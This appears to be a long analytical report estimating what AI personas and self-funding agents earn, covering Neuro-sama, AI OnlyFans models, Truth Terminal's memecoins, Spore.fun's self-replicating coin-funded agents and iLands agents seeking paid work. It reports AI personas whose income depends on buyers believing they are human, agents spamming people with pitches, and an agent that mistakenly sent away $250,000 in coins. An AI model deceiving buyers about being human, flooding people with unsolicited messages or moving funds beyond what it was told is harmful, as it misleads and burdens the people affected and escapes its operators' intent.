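Neuro-sama had nearly a million Twitch followers in January 2026, so its 7,500 subscriptions before the surge were about 0.75% of followers. The same calculation gives 33% at the end of the subathon, which is far too high to use as a forecast for another persona. Channels with large followings can have much lower shares. Kai Cenat's 19,900 subscriptions in May were about 0.1% of his 20.2 million followers, partly because he had been away. Ninja, another human streamer, had 19.3 million followers and was also outside the top ten for subscriptions, so his share was below about 0.13%. Following a channel is free, and an old account can keep millions of followers who no longer watch.

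*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of tipping. It compares the chat logs of eight ordinary Neuro-sama streams, about 21 hours in all, with those of similar streams by two human performers who use animated avatars. It divides the number of people who sent at least one paid message by the number who sent any message.

Neuro-sama received payments from 1.59% of chatters, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the two human streamers. Payers who already had a subscription contributed an average of $13.89 across the eight streams, and those without one contributed $16.04. These amounts are similar, so a subscription evidently doesn't replace tipping.

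These results also give an upper limit on tip income. The logs contain 838 paid messages, so at most 838 people paid, and together they gave at most about $13,400, or under $1,700 a stream. The total would be lower if some people paid more than once.

The same rates can be used to estimate income for a smaller persona. If 1,000 different people chat during eight streams, about 16 of them would pay, and at $15 each the operator would receive around $240. Scaling that up to a full month for the daily streamer, which is on air for 240 hours, would give nearly $2,800, but this is risky because it assumes that fans who had just paid would pay again every two or three days.

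Most viewers never write in the chat, so the share of all viewers who tip is lower than 1.59%. In the same study, 42% of the 334 fans who answered a survey had paid for Neuro-sama at some point. But Ye and colleagues had recruited them largely through fan groups, and over half watched almost every day, so applying 42% to a follower count would overstate the number of payers many times over.

Ye and colleagues argue that an AI streamer has a steadier income than a human one because its fans mostly pay to influence the broadcast. They classed 85% of Neuro-sama's paid messages as attempts to steer the broadcast, for example by asking a question or giving an instruction. Over half of the human streamers' paid messages reacted to something that had already happened. Fans can pay for an answer from the character on any day, whereas a human streamer may have to wait for an exciting moment to prompt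 payments.

The researchers measured how steady the income was with a Gini coefficient across streams, which is 0 when every stream earns the same and approaches 1 when a single stream earns everything. Neuro-sama scored 0.24, and the two human streamers scored 0.35 and 0.41. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen typical broadcasts with no special events, and 68% of respondents to their survey connected their spending with special occasions such as birthdays and collaborations. The low score is reasonable evidence that income is similar from one ordinary day to the next, but it doesn't measure how much more a subathon earns, and most of the money seems to come from subathons. Three channels are also too few to tell whether Neuro-sama's steadier income comes from being an AI or from something particular to that channel.

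A persona can also sell only so many replies. Neuro-sama received about 41 paid messages an hour, more than three times as many as either human streamer. The daily streamer responds 240 times an hour, so answering 41 paid messages would take up about a sixth of its replies. A persona that sold most of its replies would have few left for viewers who don't pay, and Ye and colleagues warn that charging for participation could drive away fans who can't afford it.

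### Claims about AI-generated models

Stories about AI-generated models on subscription sites describe much higher returns from much smaller audiences. In one, a 47-year-old man in Japan says he made $13,450 in a month by selling subscriptions to an AI-generated woman's pages on OnlyFans and Fanvue, and that his only cost was a $20 Claude subscription. The story comes from a post on X. IBTimes UK's *47-Year-Old Man Used Claude to Make $13K in a Month on OnlyFans* repeated it but warned that nobody had audited it.

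In the first week, the OnlyFans page gained 143 subscriptions and the Fanvue page 64, at $9.90 each. That makes 207 subscriptions and $2,049, but the post claims about $2,700. Tips or paid extras could explain the difference, but the account doesn't mention any. To reach $13,450 on subscriptions alone, the persona would have needed about 1,360 subscriptions in the month. That would have required an average of 384 in each of the remaining weeks, nearly twice as many as in the first.

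The share of followers who paid would also be high. The persona's TikTok account had 4,678 followers after seven days, so 207 buyers would be 4.4% of them, about six times Neuro-sama's ordinary share on Twitch. This is weaker evidence against the claim than the arithmetic, because some buyers may never have followed the account. The TikTok videos had 1.2 million views, and the operator also advertised the persona on Reddit.

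A second story, IBTimes UK's *21-Year-Old Texas Student Builds AI OnlyFans Model Using $400 MacBook*, has more consistent figures. It describes a persona called Maya that allegedly had 1,247 subscribers who spent an average of $34 each, or about $42,400 in total, close to the claimed $43,000. The costs are also more believable, at about $400 a month for rented GPUs and cloud computing, plus small setup costs. But consistent figures can still be invented, and no one has confirmed that the student or the account exists. OnlyFans requires creators to supply government identification, proof of address and a selfie before they can earn. Neither story explains how a fictional woman passed those checks, although a real person might have registered in their own name.

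AI models can earn money on such sites. Fanvue accepts them, and they accounted for 15% of its revenue in late 2023, when one of them reportedly made $23,000 in a month. A five-figure month is therefore possible for an exceptional persona, but this example doesn't show that other personas are likely to earn as much.

Some of the income may depend on buyers thinking the persona is human. One of Maya's subscribers, described as a software engineer in Berlin, allegedly sent $1,847 over three weeks because he believed he was talking to a real woman in Florida. That would be 54 times what the average subscriber spent. If customers like him bring in much of the money, labelling the persona as an AI could remove it. A former digital forensics investigator has analysed Maya's setup as a possible toolkit for romance fraud. Neuro-sama's income doesn't have this weakness. In the survey by Ye and colleagues,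 72% of fans described the character as a technical project by excellent developers, and TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* makes the same point about the people who gift subscriptions. A persona's revenue is therefore a useful guide to what a disclosed AI could earn only if its buyers know it is an AI.

### What an ordinary persona can expect

The average OnlyFans creator earns roughly $1,300 a year, or about $108 a month, according to platform data cited by IBTimes UK. The Japanese claim is about 124 times that average, and Maya's is about 400 times. A 2021 leak revealed what Twitch streamers were actually paid. Fortune (2021) reported that most streamers earned far less than the stars, and that analysts expected someone with 50 subscribers to make $500 to $700 a month. That estimate seems either too high or to include other income, because 50 subscriptions at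 $2.50 each come to only $125.

An average can be misleading. If nine creators earn $20 a month and a tenth earns $900, the average is $108, but the median creator earns $20. Incomes on these platforms are probably lopsided in the same way. Even among the 20 most-subscribed Twitch channels in early February 2026, the first had over five times as many paid subscriptions as the last.

The top earner's income also rises as more personas compete, even if typical income doesn't. In an invented market where every persona earns at least $10 a month and the share earning more than x dollars is 10/x, the median persona earns $20. The top earner would make around $10,000 among 1,000 personas and around $100,000 among 10,000, while the median would stay at $20. News coverage tends to focus on the top earner, so readers would see a tenfold rise even though the typical operator earned no more than before.

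Neuro-sama is also an unusual product. It began in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*, and Vedal spent years adding a voice, an avatar and new abilities. TechRadar doubts that a generic chatbot on Twitch could repeat its success. An operator who copied the model and streaming schedule would still lack the character's history and its community.

If a persona's subscriber count isn't published, a first estimate is its follower count multiplied by a cautious share of followers who pay. The table uses 0.1%, which is close to the share for the large human channels with many inactive followers, and 0.75%, which was Neuro-sama's share before the subathon.

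| Followers | Monthly income at 0.1% paying | Monthly income at 0.75% paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.50 | $19 |
| 10,000 | $25 | $188 |
| 100,000 | $250 | $1,875 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,500 | $18,750 |

These figures are for subscriptions at $2.50 each, before tips. A persona that sells $9.90 subscriptions on a site with a 20% commission would receive $7.92 for each, about three times as much in total if the same share of followers paid the higher price. Small personas may also do better than these percentages, because a few friends or enthusiasts can make up a large part of a small audience. For a persona with 1,000 followers, one person gifting ten subscriptions would more than double the month's income in either column, but the operator couldn't count on another such gift the next month.

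## Estimate income from crypto coins

Crypto coins can bring a persona far more money than you would expect from its follower count, because someone who hopes to profit from a memecoin may spend thousands of dollars in an afternoon, while a subscriber pays a few dollars a month. Promoters may give the persona coins, or it may receive a share of the fees on every trade of a coin.

Gifts of coins come from people who want publicity. Anyone can create a coin on pump.fun, a site for launching memecoins on the Solana blockchain, and send some of it to a persona's public wallet address. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compares such a wallet to a billboard, because people who look it up see the coin's name. If the persona posts about the coin and the price rises, the sender profits from the coins they kept. The gift costs the sender very little, and the persona can't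 pay bills with the coins until somebody buys them.

Fee income depends on how much people trade:

daily fee income = daily trading volume × fee rate × persona's share of the fee

If the fee is 1% and half of it goes to the persona, $100,000 of trading brings in $500. This is true whether the price rises or falls, because sellers pay the fee too.

### Truth Terminal's money, in order

The best-known case is a bot called Truth Terminal, or Terminal of Truths. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built it on an open-weight Llama model. It began posting on X in June 2024, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site. The Information reports that it had only a few dozen followers at first.

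In July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot had suggested in its posts $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article from the Argentine outlet MDZ, says that the bot invented a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked where to send the money, and that Ayrey then supplied a real one. According to MDZ, the first $1,000 went to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

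*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls the $50,000 an investment, but MDZ says it came without conditions, so it was a gift. At late-2026 prices, $50,000 would rent the 96 GB card from the cost estimates for nearly four years, and that card can hold a 70-billion-parameter model like Truth Terminal's. Truth Terminal could therefore have paid for its computing before anyone created a coin for it.

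Truth Terminal had been posting for months about a mock religion based on an old, vulgar internet meme when somebody launched the coin Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in its honor in October 2024. Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but this is probably wrong. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*, a price tracker's page, names a pump.fun user as the creator, and Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, also says a person created it. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the coin as a response to the bot's posts. This matters for estimating income because a coin's creator can keep a large share of the supply, while Truth Terminal had only what other people sent it.

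An X user asked the bot for a wallet address, and about 1.93 million GOAT soon arrived. On 15 October, *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain-tracking firm Arkham, valued those coins at about $635,000 and the whole wallet at about $656,000, which left about $21,000 for everything else. By late October the wallet held over 300 kinds of coin, most of which Blockworks considered worthless.

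GOAT has a supply of almost exactly one billion coins, so the 1.93 million given to Truth Terminal were about 0.19% of the total. The table shows what those coins would have been worth at various prices if the wallet had kept them all.

| Date | GOAT price | Value of all GOAT | Value of 1.93m coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | over $300m | $635,000 |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520m | $1.0m |
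| Late October 2024 | $0.85 | $850m | $1.6m |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $1.36bn | $2.6m |
| Later, undated | $0.087 | $87m | $169,000 |
| Over a year after the peak | $0.019 | $18.9m | $36,400 |
| 2026 | $0.014 | $14.1m | $27,300 |

The October prices come from Arkham and Lazar. The peak and the $18.9 million value come from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, the $87 million from KoinX's *Goatseus Maximus*, and the 2026 price from CoinGecko. At the 2026 price, the gift of tokens that once made Truth Terminal a millionaire is worth just over half of Andreessen's $50,000.

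A persona's coin wealth is the value of the coins it holds, which people often confuse with the value of all the coins. When all GOAT coins together were worth $150 million, a popular post on X claimed, in the Daily Dot's summary, that the AI was essentially worth $150 million. At that price, the persona's 1.93 million coins were worth about $290,000.

### The $50 million and $66 million peaks

The GOAT gift was worth only $2.6 million at the coin's highest price, yet MDZ says that Truth Terminal made $66 million. A BBC article by Aidan Walker from October 2025 gave two peak values for Truth Terminal's holdings, about $50 million and over $66 million. Sums that large must have come mostly from other coins, and the most likely one is Fartcoin.

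Other people created Fartcoin from an idea in Truth Terminal's posts. Early buyers then sent part of the supply to the bot's wallet, according to Squiffs in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* valued the bot's Fartcoin at $25 million, up from $40,000, when all Fartcoin was worth $873 million. There are about a billion coins, so at those values the wallet held roughly 28.6 million.

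That many coins would be worth $50 million at $1.75 each and $66 million at $2.31. The two peaks could therefore describe the same wallet at different prices, since the lower figure is 24% below the higher one and CoinGape reported that Fartcoin had just fallen 22% in a day. They could also come from trackers that counted different coins or wallets. Both are paper values, which multiply the number of coins by the latest price whether or not anyone could have sold them at that price.

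A private deal in January 2025 is better evidence of money that Truth Terminal could spend. Ayrey, who carries out the bot's transactions, announced the sale of 15 million Fartcoin to a long-term holder, to keep the coins from reaching the open market and crashing the price. CryptoRank put the price on 23 January at $1.45 and the remaining holding at over 5.1 billion coins, worth $7.41 million. It must mean 5.1 million, because only a billion exist.

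At $1.45 each, the 15 million coins had a paper value of about $21.8 million. A buyer who promises not to resell will normally want a discount, so the deal may have brought in much less. Even a tenth of the paper value would pay the always-on agent's bill on Opus 5.5, without caching, for ten years. Truth Terminal is therefore an example of a persona whose coins could pay for its computing many times over, if somebody sold them in time.

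### Why paper value misleads

Many memecoins trade through a pool, which is a stock of coins and money that a program holds and anyone can trade against. The most common kind, a constant-product pool, sets its price so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

Suppose a pool holds 10 million coins and $1 million, so the price is 10 cents. A persona owns 5 million coins with a paper value of $500,000 and sells them all. The pool now has 15 million coins. The number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars must stay at 10 million × 1 million, so the pool now holds $666,667 and the persona receives the other $333,333. The new price is $666,667 divided by 15 million, or about 4.4 cents.

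For a pool of x coins and a sale of s coins, the general rule is:

sale value = paper value × x / (x + s)

| Coins sold | Paper value | Sale value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,900 | 9.8 cents |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $90,900 | 8.3 cents |
| 5 million | $500,000 | $333,000 | 4.4 cents |
| 10 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 2.5 cents |
| 50 million | $5 million | $833,000 | 0.3 cents |

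The persona can't get more than the $1 million in this pool, however many coins it sells. Selling in small batches helps only if new buyers put money into the pool between sales. Otherwise, a hundred sales of 50,000 coins bring in exactly as much as one sale of 5 million. New buyers may not come, because anyone can see on the blockchain that the persona's wallet is selling.

The same rule can be applied to a real coin, GOAT. When GOAT's total market value was $18.85 million, CoinMarketCap listed its liquidity, roughly the value of what the pools held, as 7.64% of that, or $1.44 million. If this was all in a single constant-product pool, the pool held about $720,000 in money and 38 million coins worth the same amount. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million coins would then have sold for about $34,600, only 5% less than their paper value. Someone selling a tenth of all GOAT would have received about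 $520,000 for coins worth $1.9 million on paper.

The gap between a coin's paper value and what it can be sold for is largest for small coins. Lobstar Wilde is an AI agent that an OpenAI employee created in February 2026 and gave $50,000 in Solana's currency to turn into $1 million. A user on X asked the agent for money to treat his uncle. The agent was meant to send a small sum, but it misread a program's output and sent over 52 million LOBSTAR coins, worth about $250,000 on paper. The recipient could sell them for only about $40,000, according to Finance.ua's *ШІ-бот випадково переказав незнайомцю $250 тис. у крипті*. If there was one constant-product pool, that result would mean it had held only about $48,000. The coins' paper value later rose to $440,000, but this doesn't mean that anyone could have sold them for that much.

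Low trading volume is another warning. CoinMarketCap's *Top Terminal of Truths Tokens by Market Capitalization* lists a coin called SLOP with a total value of $66,499, but traders had exchanged only $46 of it in a day.

### Whether to sell at once or hold

An operator could avoid most of the loss from a large sale by selling just enough coins each month to pay the bill, but the price may fall while they wait. GOAT's price halved, on average, at least once every four months between its peak and CoinGecko's 2026 figure.

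Suppose the persona with 5 million coins is the always-on agent, which costs about $3,800 a month on Opus 5.5 with caching. Selling all the coins on the first day brings in $333,000, enough to run the agent for over seven years. If the operator instead sells just enough coins each month to cover the bill, and the price halves every four months, the operator must sell about 38,000 coins for the first bill and eight times as many for the bill a year later. The coins run out after about 18 months.

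Selling at once is much better than selling gradually if the coin's price falls as GOAT's did, even though it gives up a third of the paper value. If the price holds steady, gradual sales bring in more. But the operator has to choose without knowing which will happen, and the people who gave the coins will probably object to a quick sale.

In a forecast, it makes sense to value unsold coins at zero, or at most at what the pool would pay for them today. Money from a completed sale belongs in the persona's reserve, where it is easy to calculate how many months of running costs it would cover. Counting it as monthly income would imply that more coins will arrive next month.

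### How quickly fee income fades

A share of fees is easier to spend than a gift of coins if it comes in an established currency. But it lasts only as long as people keep trading, and interest in a memecoin usually fades. If fees start at $500 a day and halve every 14 days, the total they will ever bring in is:

$500 × 14 / ln 2 = about $10,100

The always-on agent costs about $127 a day with caching. Its daily fees would cover that for about 28 days, in which time it would collect about $7,500 and spend $3,500. The remaining $4,000 and the shrinking fees would then cover its costs until around day 78. Multiplying the first day's fees by 30 would have given an estimate of $15,000 a month, which is more than the coin will ever pay in total.

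The same fees go much further with a cheaper persona. All the costs in the table are for Opus 5.5.

| Persona | Cost per day | Fees fall below cost after | The whole $10,100 pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on agent, no caching | $605 | never cover it | 17 days |
| Always-on agent, 90% cached | $127 | 28 days | 80 days |
| Daily streamer, 90% cached | $14.30 | 72 days | 23 months |
| Posting account | $2.50 | 107 days | 11 years |

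The total depends heavily on the assumed 14-day half-life. It is about $5,000 with a half-life of one week and about $43,000 with a half-life of two months. An analyst with several weeks of trading data should estimate the rate of decline from that data.

Which trading volume is used matters just as much. A coin's creator normally earns fees only from trades in particular pools, while fees on an ordinary crypto exchange go to the exchange. CoinGecko's page shows $1.29 million of GOAT trading in a day, partly on such exchanges, and 28 times as much trading in derivatives, which are bets on the price that needn't involve buying any GOAT. Applying a fee rate to either figure could overstate a persona's income many times over.

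A coin that attracts enough attention can earn its makers very large fees even as it loses most of its value. Donald Trump's memecoin earned the Trump Organization and its partners $100 million in trading fees in under three weeks, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune, while the price fell from a peak of $75 to about $16. No AI persona has a US president's publicity, so this case is little help in estimating how much one could earn.

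### The Spore.fun experiment

In December 2024, the developer Marvin Tong and the computing company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, where coins were the only means of support for a population of AI agents. Hu and Rong followed it for several months. They analyzed 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

Each agent launched its own coin on pump.fun and promoted it on X. The agent ran on Phala's machines inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, and was supposed to pay the rent from its coin treasury. If the coin reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce by starting a new agent with a new coin and a randomly changed copy of its settings, such as how often to post. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value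 within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and give up any remaining money.

The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original was still running. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held $114,072.

Hu and Rong found that public excitement affected the agents' prospects more than any of their settings did. Speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as the coins appeared, before either agent had time to do much. Snipers were the other major influence. These traders and bots watched the parents' wallets and bought up each new coin the moment it launched, which left little for ordinary buyers.

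The developers responded by launching seven candidate coins and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary users complained, so the next version tested coins one after another and announced an address only when the early buying looked natural. People wrote these defenses even though the rules excluded human intervention, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that the defenses were crucial to the survival of later generations.

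The study shows that software can launch a coin, promote it and start new agents according to a rule. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could cover their running costs, because it doesn't compare each agent's income with its computing bill. Hu and Rong say that self-funding worked as designed, but an agent could reproduce only if its coin reached a target value on paper. A coin can be worth $500,000 on paper when its pool contains only $50,000.

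The agents that died did not necessarily run out of money, since the rules would also shut down an agent that could afford its rent but had missed the target. The original agent averaged about 143 posts a day. At the posting account's rate of 5 cents per post on Opus 5.5, those would cost around $215 a month, not counting the rent on Phala's machines. A balance of $114,072 would cover the posting cost for over 40 years if all of it were spendable, or for about four years if only a tenth were.

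The experiment also can't show which kinds of agent do best, because it had only 14 agents, all using the same language model, and their fortunes depended on a memecoin market that was booming when they started and later slumped. Hu and Rong conclude that the run was too short to demonstrate open-ended evolution, the continuing appearance of new forms that the project had hoped to produce.

### How many AI coins keep their value

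The coins with public records have mostly done badly. GOAT had lost 99% of its peak value by 2026. Fartcoin has lasted better, but it was worth $375 million on CoinMarketCap's list, 57% below the $873 million that CoinGape reported. SLOP was nearly worthless. Only one of the 14 Spore.fun coins still had a running agent behind it after five months.

These cases are too few to estimate a survival rate, and they probably make AI coins look more successful than they are. Fartcoin and GOAT are known because they once became very valuable, while a coin that fails on its first day gets little news coverage. Price trackers also list the largest coins first and may omit failed ones. A fair count would start with every AI-agent coin launched in a given month and check what a holder could get for each one a year later.

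Until someone makes such a count, it is safest to assume that a new persona's coin will lose nearly all its value within a year or two. A persona can still earn money from a coin that fails if it collects fees or sells its holding early.

### Who loses when a coin falls

A memecoin produces nothing, so the money sellers take out comes from buyers. When the persona in the pool example sells its 5 million coins for $333,000, the coins that other people still hold lose value. Someone who had just bought $1,000 worth at 10 cents each would then hold coins worth $444 on paper, and would get even less if the other holders sold first.

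The people who lose money are mainly those who buy late. Rogelberg reported that more than 813,000 wallets had lost a total of $2 billion on the Trump coin by February 2025, an average of about $2,500 each. They lost $20 for every dollar the coin's makers had earned in fees. If a persona's coin followed the same ratio, its buyers would lose about $200,000 for the $10,100 of fees in the earlier example. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez put losses on the Trump coin at $3.8 billion (*Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective $3.8 billion*).

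People with early information are in the best position to profit. According to a 2026 document from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, insiders bought nearly $2.6 million of Melania Trump's memecoin minutes before its public announcement and made about $100 million by selling at the peak. The coin lost about 90% of its value within weeks. Spore.fun's snipers did something similar on a smaller scale by buying before ordinary users could.

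An AI persona's operator may also have early information and influence over what the persona posts. Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million GOAT in October 2024, then worth over $800,000. He therefore stood to gain personally when the bot's posts raised the coin's price, though owning the coin doesn't show that he misused his position.

The buyers may also be the persona's most loyal followers. A fan who puts $1,000 into the persona's coin may expect to get the money back, unlike one who tips $15. If the coin collapses, that fan may also stop subscribing and tipping, so a forecast that includes coin income should include a possible drop in the persona's other income.

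## Compare with agents that had to fund themselves

Neuro-sama and Truth Terminal are well known partly because they brought in so much money, so they are a poor guide to what an unknown persona would earn. Several people have given an agent with almost no audience a small balance and the task of covering its own costs. Most of these agents sell services as well as asking for gifts, so their results also help show whether paid work could support a persona with few fans.

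### The iLands platform

iLands, which launched on 27 July 2026, lets anyone create an agent with a name, an avatar and a personality. PawLogic, a company that Kaixin Tang founded in 2025, developed it, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. Each agent has a balance of platform credits and spends them whenever it runs its model or uses a tool. (iLands calls the credits "tokens", but they are neither units of text nor crypto coins.) An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into "Deep Rest". It stops acting but keeps its memory, and it can start again once somebody adds credits.

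In a post shared by Ernie Smith (2026), a freelance writer, Tang said that a thousand credits correspond to about $1 of computing, and that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spends an average of about 230 a day, or 23 cents. The starting balance therefore lasts between 13 and 43 days.

That comes to about $7 a month. 23 cents would pay for fewer than five of the posting account's posts on Opus 5.5, or about 180 on Haiku 5.5. Tang also wrote that the company was covering a lot of the cost itself.

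At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. This share is a poor guide to how often agents fail to fund themselves, because the platform was at most 45 days old when Smith shared the post. Many agents would still have been running on their starting credits, and users could top up the rest.

iLands had over 81,000 active agents by 25 September, according to company figures reported by Mint. If each agent still spent 23 cents a day, they would cost about $18,600 a day in total. Tang estimates that users buy about 80% of the credits, so at most 20% come from other sources. That is under 5 cents a day per agent, or about $1.40 a month.

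Even that is probably too high an estimate of what agents earn from people. The other 20% may include free starting credits and payments between agents, since iLands lets agents delegate tasks to one another and support their peers. If one agent pays another 500 credits for a picture, the seller earns credits, but the two together have no more computing than before.

### Yun's empty order book

Much of what the agents sell has no obvious buyer. Koebler received offers to fact-check an article for $20, to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras and to explain what an AI agent is for a fee. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith wrote that he got over a dozen emails in three days, most offering to do his research for around $25, though he does that research for a living.

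One agent, Yun, reported in an email that Tangermann quotes that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. It had also spent two weeks pitching to outlets, hoping to earn a first $20 from outside the platform. Its email to one outlet bounced, and another had a policy against AI-written submissions.

At the platform's average rate of spending, $20 would keep an agent going for 87 days, so Yun needed only about one sale every three months to break even. An agent that made sales at random times at that average rate would still have a 74% chance of selling nothing in 26 days, so Yun's record is weak evidence that it could never break even. The low average for the whole platform is stronger evidence, because it covers tens of thousands of agents.

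The arithmetic also explains why the agents send so much email. If a pitch uses as many tokens as one of the posting account's posts, it costs 5 cents on Opus 5.5, so one $20 sale pays for 400 pitches, or 16,000 on Haiku 5.5. Like an ordinary spammer, an agent can profit even if nearly everyone ignores its emails.

The emails also burden the people who receive them. Jeff Sebo, the academic who had counted about 40 such emails in a week, later put the number at over 50. According to Inc. Russia, he decided not to answer them, partly because there were so many. Tang apologized to him on X and said iLands was reviewing limits on how often agents can send messages. Stricter limits would help the recipients, but each agent would then have to persuade a larger share of the people it wrote to.

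### Pip's $70

Pip (unrelated to the invented chess commentator of the same name) is the iLands agent with the best-known earnings. On 9 September, when it was about 12 days old, it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind who works on AI ethics. It asked for small paid jobs, such as making portraits or doing online research, and reported that it had enough resources left for about two and a half months.

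Shevlin posted the email on X, where it spread widely. iLands says one user then paid Pip $20 for a job, and a day later another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. a1.ro's *Un agent AI de doar 12 zile și-a căutat singur de muncă* gives the platform's total as $70 within 48 hours, with another $56 still to come. The $20 job was making a web page.

Reports differ on who paid the $50. newmoney attributes it to an unnamed X user. smartmania.cz's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, which also cites Shevlin's Sky News interview, says Shevlin ordered a two-page text for that price. diena.lt's *DI agentas savarankiškai kreipėsi į Kembridžo profesorių, ieškodamas mokamo darbo* also says he commissioned a two-page autobiography, but gives no price. The simplest explanation is that Shevlin was the unnamed user. If so, over two-thirds of Pip's confirmed income came from the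 person whose post made Pip famous.

The $50 is income from attention, even though Pip had to write something to get it. Any of the 81,000 agents on the platform could have produced a similar text for about the same cost, but the buyer wanted one from the agent in the news. The web page is closer to ordinary work, but the customer found Pip because of a viral post, and many free tools can make a simple web page.

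The timing also suggests that novelty mattered more than the service. a1.ro describes the person who paid $20 as Pip's first customer, so Pip had apparently earned nothing from outside the platform in its first 12 days. It then earned $70 in the next two days. Yun was asking for the same $20 that Pip received for its first job, but had no such publicity. The comparison is rough because the two offered different services.

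Other agents can't count on the same reaction. Shevlin was charmed by an email from an agent looking for work, according to smartmania.cz, but within a week Smith and Koebler were both calling such emails spam. If one iLands agent went viral every day and earned $126 (Pip's $70 plus the $56 it was waiting for), those agents' combined income would cover about 0.7% of what the platform's agents spend.

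### The agent that earned $1.11 in a month

Pip's and Yun's figures come from a company and from an agent asking for money. *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes a better documented case. In August 2026, its author gave an agent the sole task of paying for itself, along with a server and a wallet containing 21.5 USDC, a coin designed to stay worth one US dollar.

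After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11. The author checked the balance on the blockchain and has made the wallet public, so others can check it too. The gain is a net figure, so if the agent spent any money from the wallet, its income was higher than $1.11.

The author estimates that the server costs about $10 a day and describes the agent's income as "roughly 125 times short". These figures are inconsistent, because thirty days at $10 is $300, about 270 times the agent's income of $1.11. A ratio of 125 would match about two weeks of costs, so the author may have calculated it earlier or used "a month" loosely.

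Neither ratio is precise, because the author hasn't measured the server's cost. The agent wouldn't cover its costs on a cheaper server either. Anthropic's managed service for agents costs at most $58 for a 30-day month, before any charge for the model, and $58 is 52 times what this agent earned.

All of the $1.11 came from bounties, which are rewards people offer for completing a task. The agent made 50 submissions. None was rejected, and two won first place, one of them against 128 people. Yet it earned an average of only about 2 cents per submission.

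Competition explains part of this. If 129 equally good entrants compete for a $50 prize, each entry is worth about 39 cents on average, so an agent that spends more than that on computing can expect to lose money. Entrants who don't win also get nothing for their work, unlike employees and contractors, who are normally paid for theirs.

### Counting the buyers

The Manifund proposal suggests that the main problem may have been a lack of customers. To check this, it counts what agents were selling through x402, a payment system that lets a program pay for a service without a person entering card details. On 21 August, the x402 registry had 15,155 listings, with sales of about $32,000 over 30 days. A single service selling gift cards accounted for 68% of those sales.

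Gift cards make the total a poor measure of income, because a seller normally has to pay for the cards out of the price. Without the gift cards, about $10,200 remains for more than 15,000 listings, an average of 68 cents each. The median listing made 2 cents a month, so a small number of sellers must have taken most of the money. At $10 a day per server, $10,200 would pay for about 34 servers for 30 days.

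By 31 August, the number of listings had fallen to 14,441. Another marketplace, OpenTask, had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract. The author had also published 12 small programs on Apify, a marketplace for web tools, and none had any users.

The count covers only one way of getting paid, and an agent could earn more by selling through an ordinary shop or a human-run freelance site. Those usually require an account in somebody's legal name, so they are harder for an agent to use without its operator. Still, $32,000 is a very small market for 15,000 listings, and better work from each agent wouldn't bring in more buyers.

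### A diary with two budgets

An agent based in Tokyo published its accounts in a blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). It reports spending $30 a day on inference. Its only income was $50 from one client, who paid for a bot named Mention Guardian in the agent's second week.

Three weeks before that post, when the agent was 58 days old, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* gave the daily budget as $15 and the total cost as $870. Both totals can be right only if the agent spent about $71 a day between the two posts, over twice the higher budget. The later total seems to come from multiplying all 79 days by $30.

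| Assumption | Cost over 79 days | Share that $50 covers |
|---|---|---|
| $30 a day throughout | $2,370 | 2.1% |
| $15 until day 58, then $30 | $1,500 | 3.3% |
| $15 a day throughout | $1,185 | 4.2% |

All three totals are a daily budget multiplied by a number of days, so the actual bill could be lower if the agent didn't use its full allowance. In each case, the agent kept running because its sponsor renewed the budget every morning, and its earnings made almost no difference.

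It had tried several ways to find customers and readers. Two publishing sites, dev.to and Zenn, shut down its accounts without giving a reason. NEAR Agent Market, a job board for agents, rejected all its bids. It listed itself on another job site, ClawGig, and got no work. By day 79 it had published 45 articles on its own blog and was selling a $5 collection of essays, but it reported no income from either. It would have had to sell three copies a day to cover a daily budget of $15, or six to cover $30.

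The $50 was pay for work, since the client wanted a bot and could have bought one from someone else. It would also have run a much less active persona, the posting account, for over two years at $1.90 a month on Haiku 5.5. But a persona that cheap might not have been able to build the bot, and looking for the next job also uses computing.

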